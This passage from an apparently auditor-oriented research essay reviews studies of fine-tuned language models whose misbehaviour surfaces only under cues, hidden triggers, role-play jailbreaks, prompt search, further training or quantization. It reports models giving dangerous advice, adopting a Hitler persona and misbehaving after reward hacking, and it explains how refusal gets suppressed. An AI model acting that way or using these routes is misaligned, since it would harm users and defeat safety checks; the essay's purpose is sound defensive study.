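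Differential verification avoids this problem by bounding the difference directly. *NeuroDiff* (2020) takes two networks, a range for each input value, and a tolerance. It bounds the difference between the two networks' neurons layer by layer, and the check succeeds if the final bound shows that the outputs can't differ by more than the tolerance anywhere in that range. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) proves that a successful check is sound. A failed check doesn't prove that the outputs differ by more than the tolerance, because the calculated bound may be too loose. Researchers developed these methods for networks far smaller than a language model, so for now an auditor of a language model mostly has to look for bad inputs.

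### Misbehaviour that returns with a cue

Work on emergent misalignment provides the best evidence that unfamiliar inputs can expose what ordinary tests miss. In 2025, researchers found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, for example by giving dangerous medical advice. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested three of the remedies that had seemed to work: diluting the harmful training data with harmless data, training on harmless data afterwards, and inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem expected.

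The researchers asked eight open-ended questions that are standard in this research, such as how to make a quick buck, and had other models grade the answers. Then they asked the questions again with a cue from the training data added.

For the first remedy, they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes. Every fish or seafood recipe contained a poisonous ingredient, and every other recipe was safe. The poisonous recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the total. The test questions came in matched pairs, one ordinary and one about fish or the sea. After training on 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% of the time to one who wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 1.4% of the time to one planning a seafood dinner party with historical figures. It gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary versions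 of these three questions. It also did as well as the original model on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, so it would have passed two standard checks, the ordinary questions and TruthfulQA.

The paper's main text reports a misalignment rate of zero on ordinary questions for every mixture, but its appendix shows that GPT-4.1 gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even when poisonous recipes made up 10% of the mixture, and more as their share rose. The cue increased the rate in both models, but it didn't account for all the misaligned answers from GPT-4.1.

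The effect was much larger with insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, then tested the models with a system prompt (an instruction placed before the user's question) that asked for answers formatted as a Python string. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with this prompt, and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. At 90% insecure code, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%, so cutting the share from 90% to 20% barely reduced the misbehaviour that the prompt could bring out in GPT-4o. Without the prompt, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in all mixtures up to 90% insecure code.

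Averages also hid that, on certain questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate mixture and then fell as the share of insecure code grew. The researchers trained extra models to check this and found that the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap. They also saw conditional misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 with insecure code and with bad security advice. In the second case, the cue was a request to explain things to a complete beginner.

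The second remedy worked much better. Dubiński and colleagues first trained models on insecure code alone, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of harmless conversation. After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers was close to zero on ordinary questions and 0.41% with the coding prompt. They correctly describe the second rate as ten times higher, but the comparison rests on very few answers. With eight questions, 100 answers to each and three training runs, 0.41% is about ten answers out of 2,400, and most of those came from two of the questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) had found that a small number of correct examples was enough to suppress emergent misalignment. The new result qualifies that claim but doesn't overturn it, since the later training also removed nearly all of the triggered misbehaviour.

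### Cues that are hard to guess

An auditor could guess the fish and Python cues from the training data. Inoculation prompting, the third remedy, produced less obvious ones. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt describing the code as malicious. After training, harmless prompts that asked the model to be direct and honest, or to seek the truth, also brought out misaligned answers. The same prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code, which ties the misbehaviour to the fine-tuning rather than to the prompts themselves.

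In another experiment, the training data contained 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all to questions with a distinctive formatting instruction. When users included that instruction and asked for the model's name, a model trained without inoculation called itself Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculation with a prompt about adopting unexpected characters during role-play stopped this almost completely in nine of ten training runs. But putting the inoculation prompt back raised the rate in those nine models to nearly 100%. The same prompt lowered the rate to zero in the models trained without inoculation. Telling the inoculated models never to adopt unexpected characters also triggered the persona in a substantial share of answers. The results varied widely between training runs, and a second inoculation prompt produced a much narrower set of triggers.

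*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar result for a method that marks unsafe training data with an invented token. Negating the instruction that contains the token, or replacing the token with English synonyms, often still led to misaligned answers. The strength of this effect also varied greatly between runs. An auditor who tests one fine-tuned model can't assume the same training recipe will produce the same triggers next time.

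Dubiński and colleagues found that training a model on its own answers weakened the effect. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the exact inoculation prompt 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. The other prompts they tried no longer triggered the effect. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped, at least for DeepSeek-V3.1. Both changes bring the experiments closer to how AI companies use inoculation, so the worst figures above probably overstate the risk in practice.

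The clearest example from realistic training is Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), which studied models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks and, as a result, misbehaved elsewhere. As Dubiński and colleagues recount, safety training on chat-like prompts reduced misalignment on chat-like tests to zero. On agentic tests, in which a model carries out tasks instead of just answering questions, up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained, depending on the test. MacDiarmid and colleagues call this context-dependent misalignment. The example is useful for auditors because nobody had to invent an odd prompt to reveal the problem. The models misbehaved on a kind of work that people routinely give them but that the safety training had not covered.

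### Did a compensator fail?

None of these results shows that compensation caused the pattern, because they measure behaviour and at least two other mechanisms would produce the same answers.

One possibility is that fine-tuning may have added a gate, a behaviour that switches on only when the cue is present, so there is nothing to cancel on ordinary questions. In the notation above, u is zero on ordinary prompts and large on prompts about fish, and there is no v. Dubiński and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, in which fine-tuning creates both a general tendency to misbehave and one tied to a particular context, and the remedies remove mainly the general one.

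The other is a threshold, which Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) demonstrate in *Hidden, Not Deleted* using a small network that compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. They trained it to stop outputting one feature, B. In the versions they studied most closely, B still raised its internal score, but training had lowered a constant called the bias so far that the score almost never reached the level needed to produce an output. Restoring only the bias brought back part of the network's ability to detect B. The chance that it ranked an input containing B above one without it rose from 50.5%, close to guessing, to 81.5%.

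An auditor could distinguish these explanations by patching activations between the two models. If a compensator is hiding the misbehaviour, replacing only its activation with the base model's on an ordinary question should make the misbehaviour appear without any cue. If there is a gate instead, the patch would have no effect, because the harmful contribution is absent. If there is a threshold, the harmful signal would be present but too weak to affect the output, and a small boost would reveal it.

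The second half of the test uses prompts with the cue. Here the compensator's contribution should fall short of the changed component's, and making up the shortfall should stop the misbehaviour. That result is weaker evidence on its own, since any strong enough push towards good behaviour might have the same effect.

Both halves need negative controls, as Samanta and colleagues show with a second way of reviving B's output. They replaced B's internal score with its absolute value, which made the output much larger. But the network then usually ranked inputs without B above inputs with it, so the larger output did not show that the network had recovered the ability to detect B. Similarly, a patch that makes a language model produce bad answers might have damaged the model instead of uncovering what fine-tuning hid. Patches of equal size to unrelated components would help rule out such damage.

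Several studies from 2026 look inside models with emergent misalignment, mostly to find what produces the misbehaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) finds a small set of activation directions that are necessary for emergent misalignment. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, and adding them to the original model produced it. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads in models fine-tuned on different data and found that three of the top five locations were the same in every model. Either result could help an auditor find the changed component, but neither identifies anything that offsets it.

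*BLOCK-EM* (2026) contains the experiment most like the test described above. It prevented emergent misalignment by holding certain internal features in place during fine-tuning, but the misalignment came back when training continued long enough. To find out how, the researchers copied hidden states from the base model into the fine-tuned one while both processed the same prompts. The results pointed to directions that the original constraint had not covered. The method can therefore locate a route to misbehaviour, and the same comparison on prompts with and without a cue could show whether a compensator had stopped working.

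Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) come closer to explaining why particular cues work in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*. They inoculated two Qwen2.5 models, of 7 and 14 billion parameters, against several kinds of harmful advice. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% with the inoculation prompt. They then recorded each model's activations just before it answered under a range of other prompts, and compared these with its average activations on the training examples. Prompts that produced more similar activations also produced more misaligned answers, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger. Similarity in the prompts' wording and meaning was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.51.

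Kwon and colleagues call these results correlational. They also picked the layer with the highest correlation, which may make the internal measure look slightly better than it is. The finding is consistent with either a gate that opens when the model's state resembles its state in training or a compensator that stops working in such states. Either way, the practical point for an auditor is that prompts that look unrelated to the training data can still be risky if the model represents them similarly.

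Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues causally tested a related idea in a case where no compensator is needed. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), they fine-tuned models on advice that is good in one setting and bad in another. For example, telling researchers to keep and share their data is sensible, but the same advice about an app's users can violate their privacy. Across four models, this training raised the rate of misaligned answers to privacy questions from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. The rate on the standard emergent misalignment questions never exceeded 1%.

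The training questions and the privacy questions had similar activations in the base model, and fine-tuning moved them in similar directions. When Bakman and colleagues pushed the base model's activations along the average shift for the training questions, it began to give misaligned answers to the privacy questions too. They also made the two kinds of question less alike internally during fine-tuning, which reduced the misalignment in most cases. This adjustment also made the models fit the training data somewhat less well, which could account for part of the reduction.

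The change in Dubiński and colleagues' models is invisible on general tests because the tests don't include the affected subject. This is the simplest explanation for many hidden failures, and an auditor should rule it out before looking for a compensator. Compensation is present if measurements on ordinary prompts show that a component makes a sizeable new contribution with no effect on the output, since something must be absorbing it. Dubiński and colleagues have no such measurement for their models.

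These mechanisms may also not be stable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds that emergent misalignment depends heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data, and finds only limited evidence of consistent internal signs of it. A compensator found in one fine-tuned model might therefore not exist in another with the same behaviour.

### When someone searches for the input

An adversary searches for failures instead of sampling prompts at random, so they may easily find one that affects only one prompt in a million. Unlearning gives an idea of how much a search can recover. A developer trains a model to stop showing some knowledge, and the model then answers questions about it incorrectly.

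Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, applied six unlearning methods to three models, then searched for prompts that would recover the apparently forgotten answers without further changes to the weights. Averaged over the six methods, this search recovered 30.7% of the answers about a series of novels, 51.2% of those about news articles, and 54.4% of those about hazardous biology. Asking the original questions repeatedly, with some randomness in the answers, recovered 15.3%, 33.8% and 31.3%, so some of the knowledge was available even without changing the prompt.

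The biology figure may include some lucky guesses, because the questions were multiple choice and the search tried many variations of each prompt. Running the same search on a model that never had the knowledge would show how many. The search also relied on information from the model before unlearning, which an auditor with the base model would have but an outside attacker might not. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) likewise argues that persuasive prompts can bring back unlearned information through related concepts that training left intact.

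Unlearning resembles a compensated change in that training may leave the knowledge in place and add something that keeps it out of the answers. But Zhang and colleagues measured only how the prompt affected the output, so they can't say which internal parts suppressed the knowledge. Their results support the narrower conclusion that suppression can hold for the questions a developer tested and fail for differently worded questions about the same facts.

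### What jailbreaks do to refusal

Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, and research on them gives a better view of what happens inside the model. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) finds that jailbreak prompts make a model's activations less similar to the direction associated with refusal. Later work distinguishes two signals that could be involved, one for recognising that a request is harmful and one for refusing it.

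Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, studied prompts that place a harmful request inside a fictional role or scenario. Averaged over four such framings, refusal rates in four models fell from between 41.0% and 99.4% to between 0% and 10.4%. The researchers paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and measured how far apart the model's activations were for the two, both at the request and where the answer begins. They counted the separation for a plain request as 1. When role-play prevented refusal, the models still distinguished harmful from harmless requests at the request, with a separation of 0.75 to 0.80, but much less where the answer begins, at 0.09 to 0.14. When the model refused despite the role-play, the separation where the answer begins was 0.26 to 0.30.

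They then tested whether this mattered by adding the missing separation back at the start of the answer. With the best settings, this restored refusal for every request, but they had chosen those settings using the same requests. In a more rigorous later experiment on fresh requests, they replaced the outputs of three attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B with those from a prompt without the fictional scenario, and harmful compliance fell by 56 percentage points. Some of their other edits were unselective. One that countered the scenario's effect also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma.

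The work on conditional misalignment lacks this kind of internal evidence, which shows a restraining signal weakening on certain inputs while the signal that should activate it stays strong, much as b can fall while a stays at 1 in the toy example. But this evidence comes from ordinary released models, in which refusal isn't offsetting any known fine-tuning change. If refusal were masking such a change in a fine-tuned model, role-play would be an obvious way to expose it. Glass and colleagues' models, in which refusal returned while the edit against it stayed in place, would be good candidates for this test.

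Chowdhury and colleagues also found that the fictional scenario in a role-play prompt and the instructions on how to respond each had a larger effect when the other was present. An auditor who varies one unfamiliar feature at a time may therefore miss a harmful combination, because each feature can look nearly harmless alone.

Jailbreaks also differ in how they work. *HARC* (2026) compares three well-known attacks. The first weakens the refusal signal and leaves harm recognition intact, as role-play does. The second makes the request seem harmless to the model while the refusal signal is active, and the third suppresses both signals. A compensator that depends on recognising harm might keep working under the first attack and fail under the other two, so withstanding one type of attack is weak evidence that it will withstand the others.

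A successful jailbreak doesn't show by itself that fine-tuning caused damage, since role-play also defeats refusal in models that nobody has tampered with. An auditor needs prompts that the base model refuses and the fine-tuned model complies with. A search that rewards only compliance, which is all an attacker needs, may keep returning prompts that work on both models.

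## Can later fine-tuning or compression undo the cancellation?

A compensator lasts only while something preserves it. Training adjusts each weight according to how it affects the model's errors on the training examples. If none of the examples activates the compensator, its weights don't affect those errors, so training does nothing to preserve them.

In the toy example, fine-tuning shifted the score by pa − cb, with p = c = 2. Suppose later training includes ordinary painkiller questions, where a = b = 1, with the answers the base model would give. Any gap between p and c then causes errors, and training closes it. But it can do so by moving either coefficient, so both might drift from 2 to 3 without affecting these questions. The shift on the Welsh question, where a = 1 and b = 0, would then grow from 2 to 3. If the later training has nothing to do with medicine, a and b stay at zero and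 the data don't correct either coefficient.

Later fine-tuning can change weights even when its data don't correct the resulting errors. Most weights take part in several computations, so training on one subject also alters weights that matter for others. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Suppose the changed component contributes +2 and the compensator −2, and decay shrinks every weight by 10% in total. If the first contribution passes through one weight and the second through two, they become 2 × 0.90 = 1.80 and −2 × 0.81 = −1.62, which leaves a shift of 0.18.

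Later training data may also directly counteract the compensator. For example, if refusals hide the change, a developer might train the model to refuse less often. As with unfamiliar prompts, self-repair should withstand later training better than a trained offset.

Most of the evidence on this comes from unlearning, where researchers know in advance what is hidden in the model and can measure how much of it comes back.

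### Telling hidden knowledge from erased knowledge

A model can stop giving a fact because the neurons that supported it now contribute less, or because other neurons have started to oppose it. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, separated the two with attribution scores. For each neuron they calculated

attribution = activation × slope

where the slope is how fast the probability of the correct answer rises as the neuron's activation increases. A positive score means that the neuron supports the answer, and a negative score means that it opposes it.

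Suppose a neuron's support for a fact scores 0.3 before unlearning. If it scores 0.05 afterwards, unlearning has removed most of that support. If it still scores 0.3 but another neuron has gone from 0 to −0.3, the support is intact and the second neuron cancels it. Yang and colleagues call the second neuron a spurious unlearning neuron, which is a kind of trained offset.

When several unlearning methods were used to make a Llama-3.2 model with 3 billion parameters forget facts about celebrities, most methods added more opposition to those facts than the support they removed. One method, gradient difference, raises the model's error on the facts to be forgotten while lowering it on facts to be kept. It increased support for the forgotten facts in some neurons and opposition to them in others, often within the same layer. Most of the new opposition appeared in the parts of the attention heads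 that determine which tokens they attend to.

The score is only a local estimate because it uses the slope at the neuron's current activation, so it can be wrong about what would happen if the neuron were removed. Yang and colleagues don't report ablating the opposing neurons to see whether the facts returned. They did add a penalty to gradient difference that discourages new opposition, and the resulting models recovered less knowledge when trained further. This supports their explanation, though less directly than an ablation would.

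They also checked which of two answers, one correct and one wrong, the model's intermediate layers favoured. After unlearning by gradient difference, several later layers favoured the correct answer only about 20% of the time. If the model had lost the facts, that figure would be about half, so the model must still contain information about which answer is right.

### How much comes back

Yang and colleagues tested whether ordinary training would bring the facts back by training the unlearned models on 1,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset. In Llama-3.2 3B, accuracy on the forgotten facts rose from 0% to 16.7% in the model unlearned by gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on those facts, and to 33.3% in the model unlearned by gradient difference. In Qwen-2.5 3B, it rose to 63.6% in the model unlearned by gradient ascent. The other existing methods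 ended between 14.3% and 36.4%.

Most of these increases could be due to guessing. Each question had three possible answers, so random guessing would give about 33% accuracy. Yang and colleagues stopped unlearning when accuracy fell to that level. They then appear to have tested only the questions the model still got wrong, which would explain why every model starts at 0%. If later training only changed a model's guesses, its accuracy on those questions would rise from 0% towards 33%. They also reported the highest accuracy reached during training, which makes any increase look larger. Even with their own method, which was designed to prevent hiding, accuracy ended at about 13% in both models.

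The 63.6% is harder to attribute to guessing. The forget set had about 33 questions, so roughly 22 would remain after the correctly answered ones were dropped. A score of 63.6% would then be about 14 correct answers, while guessing would give about seven.

A second dataset, TOFU, avoids the problem with multiple choice. It contains questions about invented authors, and Yang and colleagues scored answers by how much of the correct answer's wording they contained. The original model scored 90 out of 100, and the unlearned models scored between 14 and 20. Training on Alpaca raised these scores by only 2 to 7 points. For models unlearned with the existing methods, training on a tenth of the forgotten questions, about four out of 40, raised scores on the rest to between 44 and 88. A return to the usual phrasing can't explain a score of 88, because correct answers paired with the wrong questions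 score only about 20.

The two datasets together only modestly support the claim that harmless training revives forgotten facts. The evidence that a few forgotten examples revive many others is much stronger.

### Comparing with a model that never knew

Yang and colleagues' experiment has no comparison model that never learned the facts, so we can't tell how much of the increase would have happened anyway. Training one usually takes too much compute for language models, but small image classifiers need little. In *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues used networks that sort photographs into ten classes. They applied a range of unlearning methods to 500 of the aeroplane photographs, and also trained a network from scratch without those photographs.

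With several unlearning methods, accuracy on the forgotten photographs fell to around 50%, about the same as in the network trained from scratch. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained all the networks further on the retained photographs alone. Accuracy on the forgotten ones rose to nearly 100% in some of the unlearned networks but stayed at about 50% in the one trained from scratch. Since this further training included no forgotten photographs, the difference must come from something that unlearning left behind.

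The result depends on the choice of photographs. A network can recognise an aeroplane in a typical photograph that was never in its training data, so a correct answer doesn't show that it remembers the photograph. The network trained from scratch got nearly all typical and randomly chosen photographs right. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore concentrated on atypical photographs, which a network usually gets right only if it trained on them. An auditor faces a similar problem, because many prompts would get the same answer whether or not the compensator still worked.

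The methods that failed had moved the weights only a short distance from their original values, while those that moved them further were more resistant. Siddiqui and colleagues also blended the weights from before and after unlearning in different proportions. For the vulnerable methods, the blended networks stayed accurate in every proportion. Blends of the original network and the one trained from scratch were much less accurate than either network.

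They then tested whether increasing the distance from the original weights makes recovery harder. One new method added random noise to every weight before training on the retained photographs, and another pushed the weights away from their original values. Both resisted recovery much better than most existing methods, but the resulting networks were less accurate on new photographs. Distance is therefore a useful warning sign, though it may not cause the resistance. Noise moves the weights and also destroys information stored in them, so this experiment can't separate the two effects.

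### Fast suppression and slow fading

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, measured how long hidden abilities survive when training stops using them. They trained small transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar in which each symbol can expand into several equivalent forms, then fine-tuned the models on sequences that used only half of these forms.

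The models soon stopped producing the deleted forms. But when a deleted form appeared in their input, their activations still represented it as equivalent to the forms they had kept, and they used it to predict what came next. This ability disappeared only after orders of magnitude more training.

The two processes depended differently on the learning rate, η, which controls how far each training step moves the weights:

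steps until suppression ∝ 1/η

steps until the representation fades ∝ 1/η²

When the learning rate η is ten times lower, suppression takes ten times as many steps and fading takes a hundred times as many. Luo and colleagues explain this through Adam, the optimiser they used, which changes a weight by roughly η at each update. If t updates all go in the same direction, the weight moves about ηt, so moving a distance d takes about d/η steps, as in suppression. If the directions are random, the updates partly cancel and the weight typically moves about η√t, so the same distance takes about d²/η² steps, as in fading.

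Measurements at three learning rates, the highest ten times the lowest, fitted both relationships. Luo and colleagues also changed the training objective so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely. The representations faded just as fast, so continued suppression of the deleted forms wasn't the cause. Pulling the weights back towards their original values during fine-tuning delayed the fading, or prevented it when the pull was strong enough. Strong weight decay made the fading happen sooner.

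A compensator that doesn't help on later training data should weaken similarly. If it raises the loss on that data, it could disappear quickly, but if it doesn't affect the loss, random drift may take a very long time to remove it. A short trial of further training at a low learning rate could detect the quick removal but miss the slow one.

Luo and colleagues also trained a 34-million-parameter model on a mixture of English and French, then on English alone. It stopped writing French well before step 100 of the English-only training. When they resumed bilingual training from step 100, its French recovered almost immediately. When they resumed from step 1,000 or later, recovery took much longer, almost as long as for a model that had trained only on English. In the artificial grammar, models relearned most levels faster than an untrained network could learn them, until the representations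 had faded, though that comparison used a single training run.

The grammar experiments also show why testing with prompts cannot replace testing with further training. The models did not produce deleted forms again when those forms were put in the prompt, even at a stage when a little training would have brought them back.

All of these models are small. Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned two Qwen2.5-Coder models, the larger with 1.5 billion parameters, to use only certain formatting styles, and found a similar separation only in some cases.

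### Why unrelated data can bring knowledge back

Random drift could explain why unused abilities fade, but it's a less natural explanation for how completely Siddiqui and colleagues' networks recovered the forgotten photographs. Two studies from February 2026 suggest that later training can push the weights in a particular direction, even when its data seem largely unrelated to what the model forgot.

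Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used networks small enough to read the learned rules from the weights, such as answering yes if inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on. They erased one rule from each network, then trained the network only on examples of the other rules, which used different inputs. They counted a rule as recovered if the network detected at least 80% of its examples within 60 passes through the data.

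Whether the network recovered the rule depended on how the rule had been erased. One method trains the network further on the rule, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original network. The rule returned in 83% of runs after this method and in 46% after gradient ascent. Both methods left the weights pointing in almost the same direction as before. Distillation trains a new network to imitate the old one without showing it the rule. It produced weights unrelated to the original ones, and no run recovered the rule from examples of the other rules.

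Kodama and colleagues then compared the weight changes during erasure with those during later training, and found that they lay almost entirely along the same line. They take this as evidence that later training partly reverses the erasure. Their measure doesn't distinguish changes that reverse the erasure from changes that continue it, and it covers only the few weights that connect one neuron to one rule at a time. But reversal is the natural reading, since the rule came back. They suspect that the rules share features, so that training on one helps restore another, but leave when and why this happens to future work.

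In language models, the wording of the new data can matter more than its subject. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a Llama-2 model forget ten of TOFU's invented authors and tested whether it could still give their full names. They then trained it on one of two sets of questions. The first set asked about the same authors, such as where they were born, and included their names. The second asked for the full names of other authors, in nearly the same words as the test questions.

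Further training on the second set revived far more of the forgotten names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, many steps of training on the first set restored none of them, while training on the second set restored names within a few steps. The questions in the second set also produced activations and weight updates more like those from the forgotten questions.

To find out why, Yoon and colleagues split each answer into its stock phrasing, such as "The full name of the author is", and the name itself. Unlearning had suppressed the phrasing much more than the name. Training on similar questions restored the phrasing, and the name then reappeared too. When they reworded the target questions in many different ways before unlearning, the phrasing and the name were suppressed more evenly, and after 50 steps of unlearning, training on similar questions no longer restored the names.

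Yoon and colleagues also re-examined a benchmark that had suggested the subject matter of the training data was decisive. Its more relevant datasets were often larger, so the models had trained on them for more steps. Most of these datasets' advantage disappeared when the models trained on each dataset for the same number of steps. In a test of knowledge about Harry Potter, training on meaningless Latin filler revived about as much of that knowledge as training on text about the character.

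However, some data are more effective than others. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave unlearned models the same amount of training on different kinds of data. The forgotten data restored performance fastest, while retained or unrelated data took longer. This is partly expected, since training on the forgotten data can reteach the material.

Xu and colleagues also found models that performed badly on everything after unlearning but recovered with brief training. Jailbreaks, other prompts and quantization did not revive these models. In some harsher settings, further training didn't restore performance either. Failing to revive something with one method is therefore weak evidence that other methods would fail too.

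### How rounding can undo a change

Quantization can undo a change without any training, because it rounds each weight to the nearest of a limited set of values. Suppose these values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.53. Both round to 0.5, so the update is lost. An update to 0.56 would survive, because that rounds to 0.6. Storing weights in 4 bits allows 16 values, while 8 bits allow 256, so the steps are about 16 times larger at 4 bits and more updates disappear.

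Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that quantization can reverse unlearning. They studied unlearning methods that also try to preserve the model's other abilities. The unlearned models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, which rose to 83% after 4-bit quantization. 8-bit quantization changed little. In models trained without the texts to be forgotten, 4-bit quantization did not increase how much of those texts the models reproduced.

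Zhang and colleagues suggested that the updates were too small to survive rounding. In a follow-up, *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) measured the updates directly in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They used gradient ascent on news articles to be unlearned and ordinary training on articles to be kept. The average weight moved by about 0.00003, while the 4-bit rounding step was 0.268, roughly 9,000 times as large. More than 99.9% of the weights rounded to the same value as before unlearning.

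At 8 bits, about 99% of the weights also rounded to the same value, but Zhang and colleagues found that forgetting mostly survived 8-bit rounding. If the results are comparable, the remaining 1% of weights can be enough to keep the knowledge hidden. The share of weights that rounding resets therefore doesn't reliably predict behaviour by itself.

Mishra and Mehreen proposed a remedy that pushes the model's logits on forgotten examples further from their original values. It did little to reduce memorisation at 4 bits. The model scored 24.4 for reproducing the forgotten articles word for word without the remedy, and between 24.2 and 37.0 with it, depending on the settings. Higher scores mean more memorisation.

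Zhang and colleagues had more success by using a higher learning rate on the parts of the model most involved in the forgotten knowledge. In one test on the Harry Potter books, the 4-bit model scored 75.6 for word-for-word reproduction with the ordinary method and 16.4 with theirs. Larger updates are more likely to survive rounding, but they can damage other abilities. With another unlearning method, the same change almost eliminated correct answers on tests of truthfulness and factual knowledge.

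Rounding a model's weights doesn't always bring knowledge back. In Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers, it restored no knowledge of the forgotten photographs at any precision that left the networks working. Further training did restore it, so resistance to rounding is no evidence of resistance to further training. The researchers suspect that language models are more vulnerable to rounding because they have so many weights that unlearning needs to move each one only slightly.

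### When the hidden change is new

Unlearning hides something the original model already knew, so returning the weights to their original values brings it back. In an auditor's case, the hidden change came from fine-tuning, so returning the weights to their base values removes both the changed component and the compensator. Rounding that completely erases small weight updates can therefore reverse unlearning, but it may be harmless in the auditor's case.

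Later training can undo the cancellation if it weakens the compensator faster than the changed component. Suppose both contributions in the toy example start at 2, and training halves the changed component's contribution every 200 steps and the compensator's every 100. After 200 steps, the changed component contributes 1 and the compensator cancels 0.5 of it, leaving a shift of +0.5. After 1,000 steps, the shift is about 0.06. An auditor who tested the model only at step 1,000 would miss the much larger shift at step 200, and a developer might well release that earlier version.

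Rounding can also affect the changed component and its compensator unequally. The experiments with DPO suggested that fine-tuning can spread an offset over thousands of neurons. Suppose the changed component's contribution comes from a single weight, which fine-tuning raised from 1 to 3, while the compensator's comes from 1,000 weights that fine-tuning lowered by 0.002 each. Quantization then rounds every weight to a whole number. The single weight keeps its full increase of 2, but each of the small decreases disappears unless it moves its weight across a rounding boundary, in which case the rounded weight falls by 1.

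If the original weights are spread evenly between the rounding boundaries, about two of the 1,000 will cross one, so the compensator still cancels 2 on average. But the number varies, and there is about a one-in-seven chance that none will cross, which would leave the whole shift of +2 uncancelled relative to a base model rounded in the same way. The chance that exactly two cross, preserving the balance, is only a little over one in four. Compression can therefore keep a large update concentrated in a few weights while removing the small changes spread across many weights that offset it.

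The evidence from unlearning applies best when fine-tuning hides an ability that the base model already had, as safety training often does. Long pretraining has usually built such an ability into many parts of the model, so later training may easily restore it. A behaviour learned from a few thousand fine-tuning examples may be less firmly established, and later training might remove it as quickly as it removes the compensator.

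Luo and colleagues' results are of limited help here because their main experiments removed old forms without teaching new ones. When they replaced some of the grammar's rules, the models first fell back on the rules that hadn't changed, then slowly learned the new ones in stages. Luo and colleagues left a full analysis of this case to later work, so their two learning-rate relationships may not hold for newly learned behaviour.

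Glass and colleagues' models would allow a closer test, because further training or rounding might weaken the models' new route to refusal but leave the original edit in place.

An auditor also has a harder search than researchers who study unlearning. Those researchers know which facts the model is supposed to have forgotten and can test for them after every round of training, but an auditor may know which component changed without knowing what behaviour would appear if the compensator failed. The hidden behaviour may also be deliberate, since people can build behaviours that stay dormant until someone fine-tunes the model.

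## If both models give the same output on every input, can their difference still matter?

The difference can still matter, but only once someone changes the weights. A function-preserving change is the best candidate for a harmless difference, because the compensation cancels it on every input.

### A change that no prompt can reveal

Take a model with two weights, u and v, and the output

y = u·v·x

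If a model's output is uvx, doubling u and halving v leaves the output the same for every x, because the product uv doesn't change. For example, if u and v are both 1, the output is x before the change and 2 × ½ × x = x after it. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys many changes of this kind in ordinary networks, such as reordering the neurons in a layer along with their weights.

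Attention heads allow the same trick. To work out how much one token should attend to another, a head multiplies the first token's vector by its query weights, giving q, and the second token's by its key weights, giving k. The attention score depends on the dot product q·k. If someone multiplies the query weights by α and divides the key weights by α, then

(αq)·(k/α) = q·k

and the head attends to the same tokens as before.

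With α = 2, the rescaled model's queries are twice the base model's and its keys are half. Patching only the base model's queries into the rescaled model would halve every score in the head, which an auditor comparing the two models' internals could easily mistake for evidence of an important change. Patching the queries and keys together would have no effect.

Many weight changes leave a transformer's function intact. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, work out which changes to attention weights do this, and count over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a model with 110 million parameters. In their tests on GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, these changes preserved the outputs to machine precision, while others caused large errors.

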